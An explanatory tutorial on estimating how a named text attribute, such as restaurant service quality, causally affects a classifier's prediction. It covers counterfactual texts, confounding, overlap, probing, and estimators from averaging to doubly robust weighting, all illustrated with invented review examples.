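# Estimating how a text attribute affects a classifier's prediction when no true counterfactual text exists

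## What it means for a text attribute to affect a prediction

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a score for each of several labels, such as the five possible star ratings of a restaurant. Its users often want to know how much one property of the text affected a score. An *attribute* is a property of a text that people can name, such as its topic, its tone or the gender of the person it describes; many papers call it a "concept". The classifier under study is the *explained model*. Estimating an attribute's effect on the model's output is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from correlations.

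*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written edits, gives four stars out of five to a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a rating classifier has scored this review. What would it have returned had the service been good?

Anyone with access to the classifier can feed it any text and read the scores. If we had the review that the same diner would have written after good service, we could score it too and see how the service affected the prediction. But that review doesn't exist, because the diner had only one dinner to write about. It is a *counterfactual text*, the text that the author would have written had one attribute been different and the text's other independent causes the same.

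In medicine, a doctor who wonders whether a drug slowed a disease can describe the alternative exactly (same patient, no drug) but cannot see how the disease would have progressed. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a classifier, the missing piece is the counterfactual text rather than the outcome. As *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) points out, the causal system is the predictor itself, and researchers can run it again. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the textual counterfactual, which is the text itself, from the prediction counterfactual, which is the explained model's output for that text. Once researchers have the text, they only need to run the model to get the prediction.

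### A causal model of the review

To pin down what "the same review after good service" means, researchers write a *structural causal model*: a set of equations, with a graph, that says which variables determine which others and where chance enters. A small invented one for the lobster review could look like this, with food, decor and crowding depending on chance alone and each ε standing for a separate source of chance:

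- service = h₁(crowding, ε₁)
- noise = h₂(crowding, ε₂)
- mood = h₃(service, ε₃)
- text = g(food, decor, service, noise, mood, ε₄)
- prediction = f(text)

A full dining room makes the waiters short-tempered and the room loud. Rude service spoils the diner's mood. The term ε₄ covers whatever else shaped the wording, including this diner's preference for seven-word reviews. We can inspect only the last equation, because f is the classifier. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, observe that the same is true of images, where the step from picture to output is known in principle but the process that led from the world to the picture may be very complex.

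In Judea Pearl's notation, do(service = good) stands for an intervention that replaces the equation for service with the value "good" and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting reviews that report good service. Those reviews come more often from less crowded evenings, so they also contain fewer complaints about noise. Crowding is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the attribute under study and other features of the text that affect the prediction. Comparing reviews that report good service with those that report bad service would therefore bias the estimated effect of service by including part of the effect of noise.

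Mood is a *mediator*, a variable through which the attribute acts on the text. A friendly welcome might have improved the diner's mood and led them to call the lobster "superb" instead of "excellent". The *total effect* of service includes the classifier's response to that warmer word. The *direct effect* is the effect of service when the mediators, here the mood, are held fixed. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) give a rule for writing substitute texts, which is to always keep the confounders fixed, and to keep the mediators fixed only when estimating the direct effect. So the edit in the toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", may be right for the direct effect but change too little of the text for the total effect.

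Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The first infers the values of the chance terms from the actual review, the second applies the intervention, and the third runs the equations again with the same chance values. The first step is impossible for a real review, because nobody knows g and seven words are not enough to recover everything about the evening and the writer that ε₄ stands for. Gat and colleagues conclude that true counterfactuals require the complete data-generating process, which is unavailable for a real problem. Even a careful human edit is therefore a guess at what the diner would have written, and Toker and colleagues treat effects computed from such edits as approximations. Researchers can follow all three steps only in a simulation, where they wrote the equations and kept the chance values.

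The equations also assume that one attribute can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when attributes exclude each other. For example, a self-service restaurant has no waiters, so their rudeness cannot be varied.

*Overlap*, also called positivity, requires every value of the attribute to occur in the data with every combination of the other attributes. For example, among crowded, noisy restaurants with excellent lobster and fine decor, some must have friendly waiters and some rude ones. If all of them have rude waiters, no existing review can show how the classifier responds to praise for the service in such a place. Someone could still write such a review and submit it to the classifier, but there would be no real review to compare it with.

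Overlap can easily fail in text because the wording can reveal the attribute. For example, reviews that say "We left no tip" hardly ever praise the waiter, so an analyst who compares only reviews containing that phrase will find complaints but almost no praise to compare them with. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) covers a related problem, in which the treatment is outside the text but the text contains the confounders. It distinguishes overlap failures in the confounders themselves, which make the effect impossible to identify from the data, from failures caused by redundant words, which only make the estimate noisier.

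### The average effect and the individual effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the *causal concept effect* (CaCE) in 2019, for image classifiers. It is the average treatment effect of the medical statisticians with a classifier's output as the outcome. For the service attribute:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(service = good)] − E[f(X) | do(service = bad)]

X is a text that the causal model generates, f(X) is the classifier's output, and E takes the mean over all the evenings and writers that the model allows. The *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE), which Abraham and colleagues made the centre of their benchmark, concerns one actual review x that complains of the service, and keeps that review's own chance terms ε:

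ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(service = good), ε] − f(x)

If ε includes every source of chance, only one counterfactual text x′ is possible, and the formula shrinks to f(x′) − f(x).

Suppose the classifier has three labels, positive, neutral and negative, and gives the lobster review the probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Suppose also that the true counterfactual text exists and gets (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Subtracting the first set of probabilities from the second gives the individual effect, (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). Good service would have lowered the probability of "negative" by 0.3, mostly in favor of "positive". The entries sum to zero because each set of probabilities sums to one. If a second complaining review has the individual effect (0.4, −0.1, −0.3), the mean of the two effects is (0.3, 0, −0.3), where the "neutral" entry is zero because the two opposite changes cancel.

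Some papers report a single number instead of a list. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) adds up the absolute values of the entries, which for the lobster review gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. (The paper's own example uses the same two sets of probabilities, with the original and counterfactual swapped.) The sum measures how far the output moved but not in which direction. On a star scale, researchers can instead compute the difference between the most probable ratings before and after, which keeps the direction but misses any movement too small to change which rating is most probable.

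The effect also depends on which texts it is averaged over. The two-review mean above covers only diners who complained, whereas the formula for CaCE covers all diners. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, which score chatbots' answers. They separate the effect among texts that have an attribute from the effect among texts that lack it, and warn that the two can differ substantially. For example, the effect of adding good service to the complaining reviews may differ from the effect it already has in the contented ones.

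### Output, true label and internal encoding

CaCE and ICaCE measure how much service affects the classifier's output, not how much it matters to diners. The two are easy to confuse because the classifier learns from diners' ratings. But a classifier could ignore every word about waiters, and service would then have no effect on its output even if good service raised diners' ratings by a star.

Abraham and colleagues measured both quantities on their edited reviews. When an edit changed the service from bad to good, human readers' ratings of the text rose by 0.98 stars on average, and the output of a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rose by 1.42. For food, the increases were close, at 1.84 and 1.90 respectively. Some of the gap for service may come from the choice of reviews rather than from the classifier overreacting to service, because each average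 covers a different set of edited pairs. Human ratings rose by 0.91 when an edit removed a complaint about service, and by 0.53 when an edit added praise to a review that hadn't mentioned service. On a single set of reviews, those two increases would add up to the increase from bad to good, but here they total 1.44 rather than 0.98. An explanation of this classifier must still give an effect near 1.42, whether or not human ratings change by the same amount.

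People can also confuse the attributes a model encodes with those that affect its prediction. A neural network represents each text as a long list of numbers, and researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict an attribute from that list. If a probe can detect rude service, the list contains information about it, but the rating may or may not depend on that information.

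Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT predicts words using the properties it encodes. They erased six grammatical and naming properties of words from BERT's encoding, one at a time, and measured how well it could still predict words. Their algorithm trains a linear probe to detect the property, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no probe beats guessing the most common value. A probe was 85 percent accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, against 59 percent for guessing the most common value. Yet erasing this property left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 percent. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut it to 12 percent, while removing equally many random directions cut it only to 56. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the loss in word-prediction accuracy. Six is a small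 sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that an encoded property is not necessarily used, at least in the layer they examined.

Their findings of large drops are less secure than their finding of no drop. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original erasure algorithm with two newer ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than the original algorithm did, which makes it hard to blame the missing property for the damage. The newer methods did not have this problem. More recent work still supports the basic distinction between information a probe can detect and information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), switching off internal features that the probe and the model shared flipped the model's output far more than switching off the same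 number of features that only the probe relied on. Erasure does not test whether information is sufficient to produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts it with activation patching, where researchers test this by copying part of the encoding of one input into the processing of another.

### Removing an attribute and changing its value

Changing an attribute's value ("had the service been good") can affect a prediction quite differently from removing the attribute ("had the diner left the service out"). In the BERT classifier of Abraham and colleagues, replacing a complaint about service with praise added 1.42 stars, while deleting the complaint added 0.89. It is hard to interpret an estimate without knowing whether the attribute was removed or what value replaced it.

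This difference determines which methods fit which question. A *counterfactual representation* is a model's internal encoding of a text, altered so that it no longer carries the attribute. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues require two texts that differ only in the attribute to have the same altered encoding. The classifier would then receive the same encoding for the lobster review and its friendly-waiter version. Such an encoding can approximate removing the attribute, but it can't show how praise would have changed the prediction. It also differs slightly from the encoding of a review that doesn't mention the service. A classifier can still detect from "Excellent lobster and decor" that the diner left the service out, while a perfect erasure removes even that information.

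Changing an attribute by editing the words is harder than it may seem. Replacing "rude" with "friendly" turns the lobster review into "Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter", where the "but" still signals a disappointment. The toy edit of Abraham and colleagues changes the conjunction too. Service is an easy case, since it occupies two words at the end of the sentence, but other attributes spread through the whole text. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues discuss a news commentary about a politician. They expect that a classifier could probably still identify the politician with the name deleted, because the text would still contain related topics, events and people. Topic is even harder to edit. To turn the lobster review into a book review, an editor would have to replace the lobster, the decor and the waiter, and it is unclear what "everything else the same" would then refer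 to.

Part of the difficulty is that the attribute itself can be ambiguous. "Good service" could mean a polite waiter or a fast one, and if the classifier responds differently to the two, there is no single effect of good service to estimate. Reber and colleagues accept some ambiguity as unavoidable and suggest describing the intended change in plain language. The survey by Feder and colleagues gives an example where a plain-language description is not enough. An editor converting an American text into British English will certainly change "colors" to "colours", but whether to change "congress" to "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter is a mediator, itself a consequence of where the author lives, and on whether the editor wants the total effect or the direct one.

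## How correlated attributes bias an estimate

Reviews that diners have already written rarely differ in one attribute alone. Restaurants with good cooks often have good waiters too, so a review that praises the waiter is likely to praise the lobster as well. To see what this does to an estimate of the effect of service, take an invented classifier whose score depends on only two attributes:

score = 0.2 + 0.5 × (good food) + 0.3 × (good service)

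Each bracket equals 1 if the review reports that attribute as good and 0 if bad. Half of the reviews report good food, half report good service, and the two attributes agree in 80 percent of reviews. If service does not influence food, the effect of service is 0.3 for every review. The last column of the table is for another classifier, discussed below.

| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Score | Score of the other classifier |
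|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| good | bad | 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| bad | good | 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| bad | bad | 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An analyst who doesn't know the formula might compare the mean score of good-service reviews with that of bad-service reviews. Four in five good-service reviews also praise the food, so their mean is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The mean for bad-service reviews is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. The difference is 0.6, twice the true effect. Writing it out shows where the excess comes from:

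difference = 0.3 + 0.5 × [P(good food | good service) − P(good food | bad service)] = 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6

The second term, the bias, is the effect of food on the score times the gap in how often the two groups report good food, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Correlation with an attribute that the classifier ignores therefore causes no bias. Collecting more reviews doesn't reduce the bias, because the gap stays at 0.6. The plain difference for food is also too large, at 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. The two differences add up to 1.28, although changing both attributes from bad to good raises the score by only 0.8.

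The remedy is to compare like with like. Among reviews with good food, good service goes with a score of 1.0 and bad service with 0.7. Among reviews with bad food, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. Both comparisons give 0.3. Statisticians call this stratifying on food, and the general version is the *adjustment formula*:

E[f(X) | do(service = s)] = Σ P(z) × E[f(X) | service = s, z]

The sum runs over every value z of the attributes the analyst holds fixed, here good and bad food. The plain comparison differs only in its weights. It weights each food value by its share among reviews with service s instead of its share among all reviews. The correct weights, the shares among all reviews, give a mean score of 0.75 under good service and 0.45 under bad service, a difference of 0.3.

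Correlation can also hide an effect. The other classifier in the table is meant to find restaurants where the kitchen rather than the waiting staff is at fault, and its score is 0.7 − 0.5 × (good food) + 0.3 × (good service). Good-service and bad-service reviews both have a mean score of 0.6. An auditor who looked only at the plain difference would conclude that service has no effect on the score, although good service raises every score by 0.3. If the food coefficient were −0.6, the plain difference would even be slightly negative.

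Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, studied how politeness affected responses to complaints that consumers had sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than the others to get a response within 15 days. After adjusting for the rest of the text, they estimated that politeness raised the probability by 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 17 to 23. They think a positive effect is more intuitive, but nobody can check the estimate against a true value because the outcome is a real response rather than a classifier's score.

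### The same numbers under a different causal graph

Treating half of the 0.6 as bias assumes that service does not influence food. This could be true if a good manager hires both good cooks and good waiters. The manager then affects the score through the food, and holding food fixed blocks that route even if no review mentions the manager.

But suppose the two attributes agree so often only because slow waiters let the food go cold. If we made service good everywhere, 80 percent of reviews would report good food and the mean score would be 0.9. If we made it bad everywhere, those figures would fall to 20 percent and 0.3, so 0.6 is now the correct total effect of service. Food is now a mediator, and stratifying on it gives the direct effect of service, which is 0.3.

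Both stories produce the same table, so we can't tell which is true from such reviews, however many we collect. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues point out that causal questions require knowledge or explicit assumptions about how the data arose. Here, someone who has watched the dishes wait on the counter has knowledge that the reviews and scores don't contain. If the manager and the cold food both play a part, the total effect is between 0.3 and 0.6. To find it, we would need information about the manager, because stratifying on food would also remove the part of the effect that passes through cold dishes.

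Holding more attributes fixed can make an estimate worse, even when none of them is a mediator. This can happen when one of them is a *collider*, a variable that both the attribute and the outcome influence. Suppose food and service are unrelated, with a quarter of reviews in each row of the table, so the plain difference for service gives the correct effect, 0.3. A website puts a review on its front page if the review praises the service or if the first classifier gives it at least 0.7. Good-service reviews on the front page have a mean score of 0.75. The only bad-service reviews on the front page are those with good food, which score 0.7. An analyst who studies only front-page reviews would therefore estimate the effect of service as 0.05.

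### Correlation in training and correlation in measurement

Attributes can be correlated in the classifier's training texts, in the texts an analyst uses to study it, or in both. Correlations in the two sets of texts cause different problems.

Suppose diners' ratings depend only on the food, but the quality of food and service matches in most of the training reviews. A classifier may learn to use words about waiters as extra evidence about the food, and good service might then add 0.3 to its score. This is a real effect on the output, so a correct estimate should include it. If the analyst stratifies their own sample by food quality, the estimate stays at 0.3.

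A second classifier, trained on balanced data, ignores service and gives a score of 0.2 + 0.5 × (good food). An analyst tests it on reviews where food and service agree 80 percent of the time. The plain difference for service is 0.5 × 0.6, which is again 0.3, but this time all of it is measurement error. The developer of the first classifier may want to retrain it on different data, but here the analyst needs a better comparison and the classifier can stay as it is.

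Feder and colleagues describe how correlated attributes could lead to a false accusation of political bias. In their example, the predictions of a sentiment classifier for news articles might correlate strongly with mentions of a controversial politician. But articles about that politician may also contain more loaded adjectives, and the classifier may be responding only to those. An explanation based on correlations alone can't separate the two possibilities.

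### When some combinations are missing

Analysts often take their texts from the same source as the training data, so a correlation that shaped the classifier also affects the measurement. In the extreme case, food and service agree in every review. Compare three classifiers:

- 0.2 + 0.5 × (good food) + 0.3 × (good service)
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (good food)
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (good service)

All three classifiers give 1.0 when food and service are both good and 0.2 when both are bad. Their scores on the existing reviews are identical, yet the direct effect of service is 0.3, 0 and 0.8 respectively. The adjustment formula requires the mean score of reviews with good food and bad service, but there are no such reviews, a problem known as a failure of overlap. Statistical software may still return an estimate, but it would come from the software's built-in assumptions about how to divide the 0.8 between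 food and service.

When overlap is poor but not absent, estimates are noisy. Suppose the scores of 1,000 reviews vary around the values in the table because of differences in wording, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each row. With 80 percent agreement, each of the rarer combinations has 100 reviews, and the stratified estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.03. With 99 percent agreement, each has only five reviews, and the margin grows to about ±0.12. Adjusting for more attributes makes overlap harder to achieve, since twenty yes-or-no attributes have over a million combinations.

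One way to ease the problem is to estimate the effect only among reviews that report good service. This narrower estimate requires comparable bad-service reviews for each good-service review, but bad-service reviews don't need good-service counterparts.

A more basic objection to adjusting for a text is that the full text reveals the attribute. An analyst who doesn't know which attributes are confounders might condition on the exact words of the lobster review. The probability that it reports rude service would then be 1, because no identical review reports friendly service. Overlap would fail in the same way for every text.

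Gui and Veitch argue that an analyst doesn't need to hold the whole text fixed. They divide it into parts that depend only on the attribute under study, only on other attributes, or on both. Suppose the attribute is service and the text is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". The words "rude waiter" depend on the service, "Excellent lobster" depends on the food, and "but" depends on both because it marks the contrast. The analyst can correct for confounding without the wording that depends only on service. Once that wording is left out, the rest of the text may no longer reveal how the service was.

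Nobody has to mark these parts by hand. Suppose Y is the outcome, A is the attribute (1 for good service, 0 for bad) and X is the text. Gui and Veitch define Q(a, X) as the expected value of Y for text X when A = a, and they adjust only for the pair η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X)). In the worked example, this pair is (0.7, 1.0) for every review with good food and (0.2, 0.5) for every review with bad food, so it shows whether the food was good but not whether the service was. Stratifying on the pair gives an estimated effect of 0.3.

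Their theorem states that the following quantity can be computed from observed data:

effect = E[ E(Y | η(X), A = 1) − E(Y | η(X), A = 0) ], with the outer mean over texts that have A = 1

The estimated effect is a form of direct effect, because the wording that depends on both attributes stays fixed. The theorem makes three assumptions. The causal graph must be right, including the claim that the text contains all common causes of the attribute and the outcome. Overlap must hold given the parts of the text that depend on other attributes. Readers must also perceive the attribute as the writer intended it.

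The argument also requires that the wording specific to the attribute affect the outcome only by conveying the attribute's value. This condition is hard to meet when the outcome is a classifier's score. If a classifier penalizes "rude waiter" more than "slow waiter", then Q depends on how the diner phrased the complaint, and the pair may still reveal the service. Analysts can check for this by testing how well η(X) predicts the attribute. A nearly perfect prediction would mean that overlap still fails. The check depends on an accurate estimate of Q, which for each text includes the expected outcome under an attribute value the text doesn't have.

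Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The attribute was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. A neural network estimated Q, and a second model estimated the probability of the attribute from the pair. Across eight settings with true effects of 0 or 1, the average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114. Using the network's estimates of Q alone gave errors from 0.076 to 0.563, although this simpler method did better in one setting. The full method's 95 percent confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true effect in 57 to 87 percent of runs, compared with at most 2 percent for the simpler method. Because the single confounder was easy to detect in the text, the test gives little evidence of how the method handles confounders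 that are harder to detect.

### Attributes that nobody labelled

Stratifying on food worked in the example because we knew how each review described the food. Real reviews also mention prices, parking and birthdays, and no list of attributes covers everything in a text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) bounds the bias that such omissions can cause. The paper studies how an attribute of a text affects readers, but the same mathematics applies when the outcome is a classifier's score. The *isolated effect* is the mean change in the outcome when the attribute changes and the rest of the text keeps the same distribution. The *natural effect* also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. In the example, the isolated effect of service is 0.3 and the natural effect is 0.6.

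The limit, which they adapt from general work on omitted variables by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, is:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

An analyst can estimate σ and ν from the data but must guess C_Y and C_D. σ is the typical error in predicting the score from the labelled attributes. ν measures how poor the overlap is and equals the root mean square of the texts' weights, where each weight is 1 divided by the probability of the text's attribute value given the other labelled attributes. C_Y describes how much the omitted attributes would improve the prediction of the score, and C_D describes how much they would change the weights.

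Suppose nobody had labelled food in the worked example. The best prediction would be 0.9 for good-service reviews and 0.3 for the rest. It would be off by 0.1 in 80 percent of reviews and by 0.4 in the others, which makes σ 0.2. Each value of service occurs in half of the reviews, so every weight is 2 and ν is 2. The product of σ and ν is 0.4, so a bias of 0.3 requires C_Y × C_D to be at least 0.75.

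Since we invented the example, we can also compute the two unknown factors. Food explains all the remaining variation in the score, so C_Y is 1. If we include food, the weights become 1.25 for common combinations and 5 for rare ones, and the mean squared weight rises from 4 to 6.25. C_D is the square root of that relative increase, which is 0.75. The limit is therefore 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.3, which equals the bias we found. In general, the bias may be smaller than the limit.

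In practice, an analyst can instead ask how strong an omitted attribute would have to be to overturn the result. Lin and colleagues define a *robustness value* as the size of the estimate divided by σ × ν. Here it is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so C_Y × C_D would have to reach 1.5 before the bias could account for the whole estimate. A single yes-or-no attribute as common as good service would have to explain all the remaining variation in the score and agree with service in about 92 percent of reviews. Someone who knows restaurants can judge whether such an attribute is likely to exist.

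Describing the text in more detail usually lowers σ but raises ν. In the example, adding food reduces σ from 0.2 to 0 and increases ν from 2 to 2.5, which is a good trade. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, which depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while adjusting for two to nine of the others. Adjusting for more categories brought the estimates closer to the truth, and the gain in prediction outweighed the loss of overlap. This case was favorable because the ten categories included everything that affected the votes except random noise.

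A harder test used Reddit posts by people taking the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide, with a clinical trial as the reference. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of describing the posts numerically. One of the most detailed, from a language model called MPNet, had by far the worst overlap. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved its estimate into the trial's confidence interval. For one of the most robust descriptions, they also measured how much information they lost when they left out relevant categories, such as exercise, or masked drug names and body weights. Losing that much information would not have changed the sign of the estimate. But the ordinary confidence intervals for every description included zero, so chance could still explain the result. The comparison also doesn't rule out a sign change from omitted attributes stronger than the ones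 they removed.

Stratifying on a labelled attribute can still leave bias if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the food labels in the worked example are wrong in a random 10 percent of reviews. Among reviews labelled "good food", the food really is good in 97 percent of those with good service but in only 69 percent of those with bad service. Stratifying on these labels gives an estimate of about 0.44, so it removes only about half of the bias.

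### Order-faithfulness

Sometimes a ranking is enough. An employer may only want to know whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method *order-faithful* if, for any two attribute changes C₁ and C₂:

E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

S(C) is the number the method assigns to a change, and E is its mean over datasets drawn from the same source. The definition compares signed effects, so a change that lowers the score by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1.

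A biased method may or may not rank attributes correctly. In the worked example, the plain differences of 0.68 for food and 0.6 for service are both too large, but they correctly rank food first. Suppose we add decor, which the classifier ignores. If decor agrees with food in 98 percent of reviews and is related to service only through food, its plain difference is 0.65, which ranks it above service even though it has no effect on the prediction.

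Gat and colleagues prove a two-part theorem for models that output a single number. The first part concerns methods that replace each missing counterfactual text with an approximation. It assumes that the model's output for the approximation equals its output for the true counterfactual plus an error with mean zero. The errors then cancel on average, so the method's expected result equals the causal effect for every attribute change. The expected results therefore rank the attribute changes in the same order as the causal effects do.

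The second part concerns what Gat and colleagues call non-causal methods, which use only the texts, the model's outputs and the values of the attribute under study. They show that any process that generates texts can be modified slightly so that, for some model, such a method ranks two changes in the wrong order. Unless the method already fails on the original process, they add a hidden confounder and build a new model that looks the same in the observed data but has a different causal order.

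The construction is easier to follow with numbers. Let food and service be unrelated, with effects of 0.5 and 0.3. Add a hidden variable that always matches the food unless someone intervenes. The new model adds 0.4 to the old score when the food is bad and subtracts 0.4 when the hidden variable is bad. In every naturally occurring review the two changes cancel, so a non-causal method gives the same answer as before and ranks food first. But an intervention that changes the food from bad to good leaves the hidden variable alone. It removes the added 0.4 without removing the subtraction, and the effect of food falls to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, below that of service. (The formula printed in the paper has the signs of these two terms reversed, which would make the effect of food larger. With the signs given here, the proof works.)

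The new model needs what Gat and colleagues call "oracle access" to the hidden variable, whereas an ordinary classifier receives only the text. They suggest that the hidden variable could instead modify the text before the model reads it. Perfectly correlated attributes lead to the same conclusion without an oracle. The classifiers 0.2 + 0.8 × (good food) and 0.2 + 0.8 × (good service) give identical scores when food and service always agree, but food has the larger direct effect in the first and service in the second. No calculation from those reviews and scores can rank the effects correctly for both classifiers.

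The second part of the theorem shows that no non-causal method is safe without further assumptions, not that every such method fails on every classifier. The definition of "non-causal" is also broader than the name suggests. Gui and Veitch's estimator counts as non-causal because it uses only texts, outcomes and attribute values, yet it gives the right answer when their assumptions hold. Even a method that uses a similar real review as the stand-in can fit both definitions. The main difference between the two parts of the theorem is therefore the assumption that the errors average to zero.

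That assumption is hard to check without the true counterfactuals, and the result holds only for averages. A small sample can still produce the wrong order, and the theorem does not cover rankings for a single text, which Toker and colleagues later turned into a benchmark score. Systematic errors are worse because they don't shrink as the sample grows. For example, a rewriter might change every remark about service but miss half of the remarks about food, which are spread throughout the review. If changing the food remarks then moves the score by 0.25 instead of 0.5, service will rank above food no matter how many reviews the analyst collects.

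## Estimates from existing texts by averaging, regression and matching

The simplest estimators need no new text. An analyst runs the classifier on existing restaurant reviews and compares the scores. The methods differ in which reviews they compare and how many labeled attributes they require.

Eight invented reviews show how these methods work. The classifier is the earlier one with an added penalty: score = 0.2 + 0.5 × (good food) + 0.3 × (good service) − 0.2 × (complaint about prices). It ignores decor. The analyst has labels for food, service and decor, but not for complaints about prices.

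| Review | Food | Service | Decor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | good | bad | good | 0.7 |
| Cold soup, grubby room, and the waiter ignored us. | bad | bad | bad | 0.2 |
| Tough steak and slow service in a pretty room. | bad | bad | good | 0.2 |
| Stale bread, peeling walls and sullen staff. | bad | bad | bad | 0.2 |
| Great pizza in a cozy room, and the staff were lovely. | good | good | good | 1.0 |
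| Excellent lobster and decor, friendly waiter, shocking prices. | good | good | good | 0.8 |
| Disappointing lobster, but excellent decor and a friendly waiter. | bad | good | good | 0.5 |
| Superb duck and kind staff, shame about the plastic chairs. | good | good | bad | 1.0 |

We want to know what effect good service would have had on the score of the review at the top. Its counterfactual text, "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", would score 1.0, so the true effect is 0.3.

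### Averages and regressions

CONEXP, short for "conditional expectation", is the mean score of good-service reviews minus the mean score of bad-service reviews, in this case 0.825 − 0.325 = 0.5. Goyal and colleagues used it as a baseline. The method needs only one label per review, for the attribute under study. It assumes that everything else that affects the score is equally common in both groups, which is usually the first assumption to fail. It fails in the table, where three of the four good-service reviews praise the food but only one of the four bad-service reviews does.

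As Abraham and colleagues note, CONEXP also gives the same estimate for every review. Adding that estimate, 0.5, to the lobster review's score of 0.7 would give 1.2, which is more than this classifier can return.

The *S-Learner* uses the other labels too. (The S stands for "single", since one regression covers the reviews with good service and those with bad.) It takes three steps:

1. Label every attribute in every review.
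2. Fit a regression that predicts the classifier's score from those labels.
3. Put the attributes of the review in question into the regression twice, once with good service and once with bad, and subtract the two predictions.

An ordinary linear regression on the eight reviews estimates the effect of service at 0.27. This is slightly below 0.3 because the only complaint about prices is in a good-service review, and the regression attributes part of the complaint's penalty to service.

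The S-Learner assumes that the attributes combine as they do in its formula. Suppose another classifier responds to service only when the food is good, so that good service adds 0.5 to its prediction for reviews that praise the food and nothing for the rest. If half of the reviews praise the food, and the service rating matches the food rating equally often in both halves, a linear regression without an interaction term will estimate an effect of 0.25 for every review. This is the correct average effect but is wrong for each individual review.

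Abraham and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which is slightly more flexible. It adds up the attributes' contributions in log-odds and converts the sum into a probability. A contribution of 1 from good service raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.9 only to 0.96. The estimated effect can therefore differ between two reviews, but only if their labels differ. To explain a new review, they took its labels from attribute classifiers, since nobody would normally have labelled it by hand.

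### Adding a weighting correction

Weights can correct regression errors. This example uses the original classifier, without the penalty for prices, and the sample in which food and service agree in 80 percent of reviews. As in the bound on omitted attributes, each review's weight is 1/p, where p is the probability of its service value given its food, so rare combinations get large weights that make up for their rarity. The weights of bad-service reviews are then multiplied by −1. The mean of weight × score over all reviews is 0.3, the true effect.

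Suppose an analyst fits a regression that ignores food. It predicts 0.9 for good service and 0.3 for bad, so by itself it would estimate the effect as 0.6.

| Food | Service | Share | Score | Crude prediction | Weight | Weight × (score − prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| good | bad | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 | −5 | −2 |
| bad | good | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | −2 |
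| bad | bad | 40% | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.25 | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column, weighted by the shares, is −0.3. Adding it to the crude estimate gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Statisticians call this kind of estimator *doubly robust* because it gives the right average if either the regression or the weights are right.

In long texts the weights are hard to compute, because overlap is often poor. For some texts p is then tiny, and small errors in p become huge errors in 1/p. A newer family of estimators learns the weights directly. The weight function α is called the *Riesz representer* after the mathematician Frigyes Riesz, and its defining property is that, for any well-behaved function g,

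E[α(X, A) × g(X, A)] = E[g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)]

Here A is the attribute (1 or 0) and X is everything else about the text. A neural network can learn α by minimizing

E[α(X, A)² − 2 × (α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))]

This expression does not contain the true weights or p. For reviews with good food in the example, it is 0.8a² + 0.2b² − 2(a − b), where a is the weight for good service and b is the weight for bad service. It is smallest at a = 1.25 and b = −5, which are the weights in the table.

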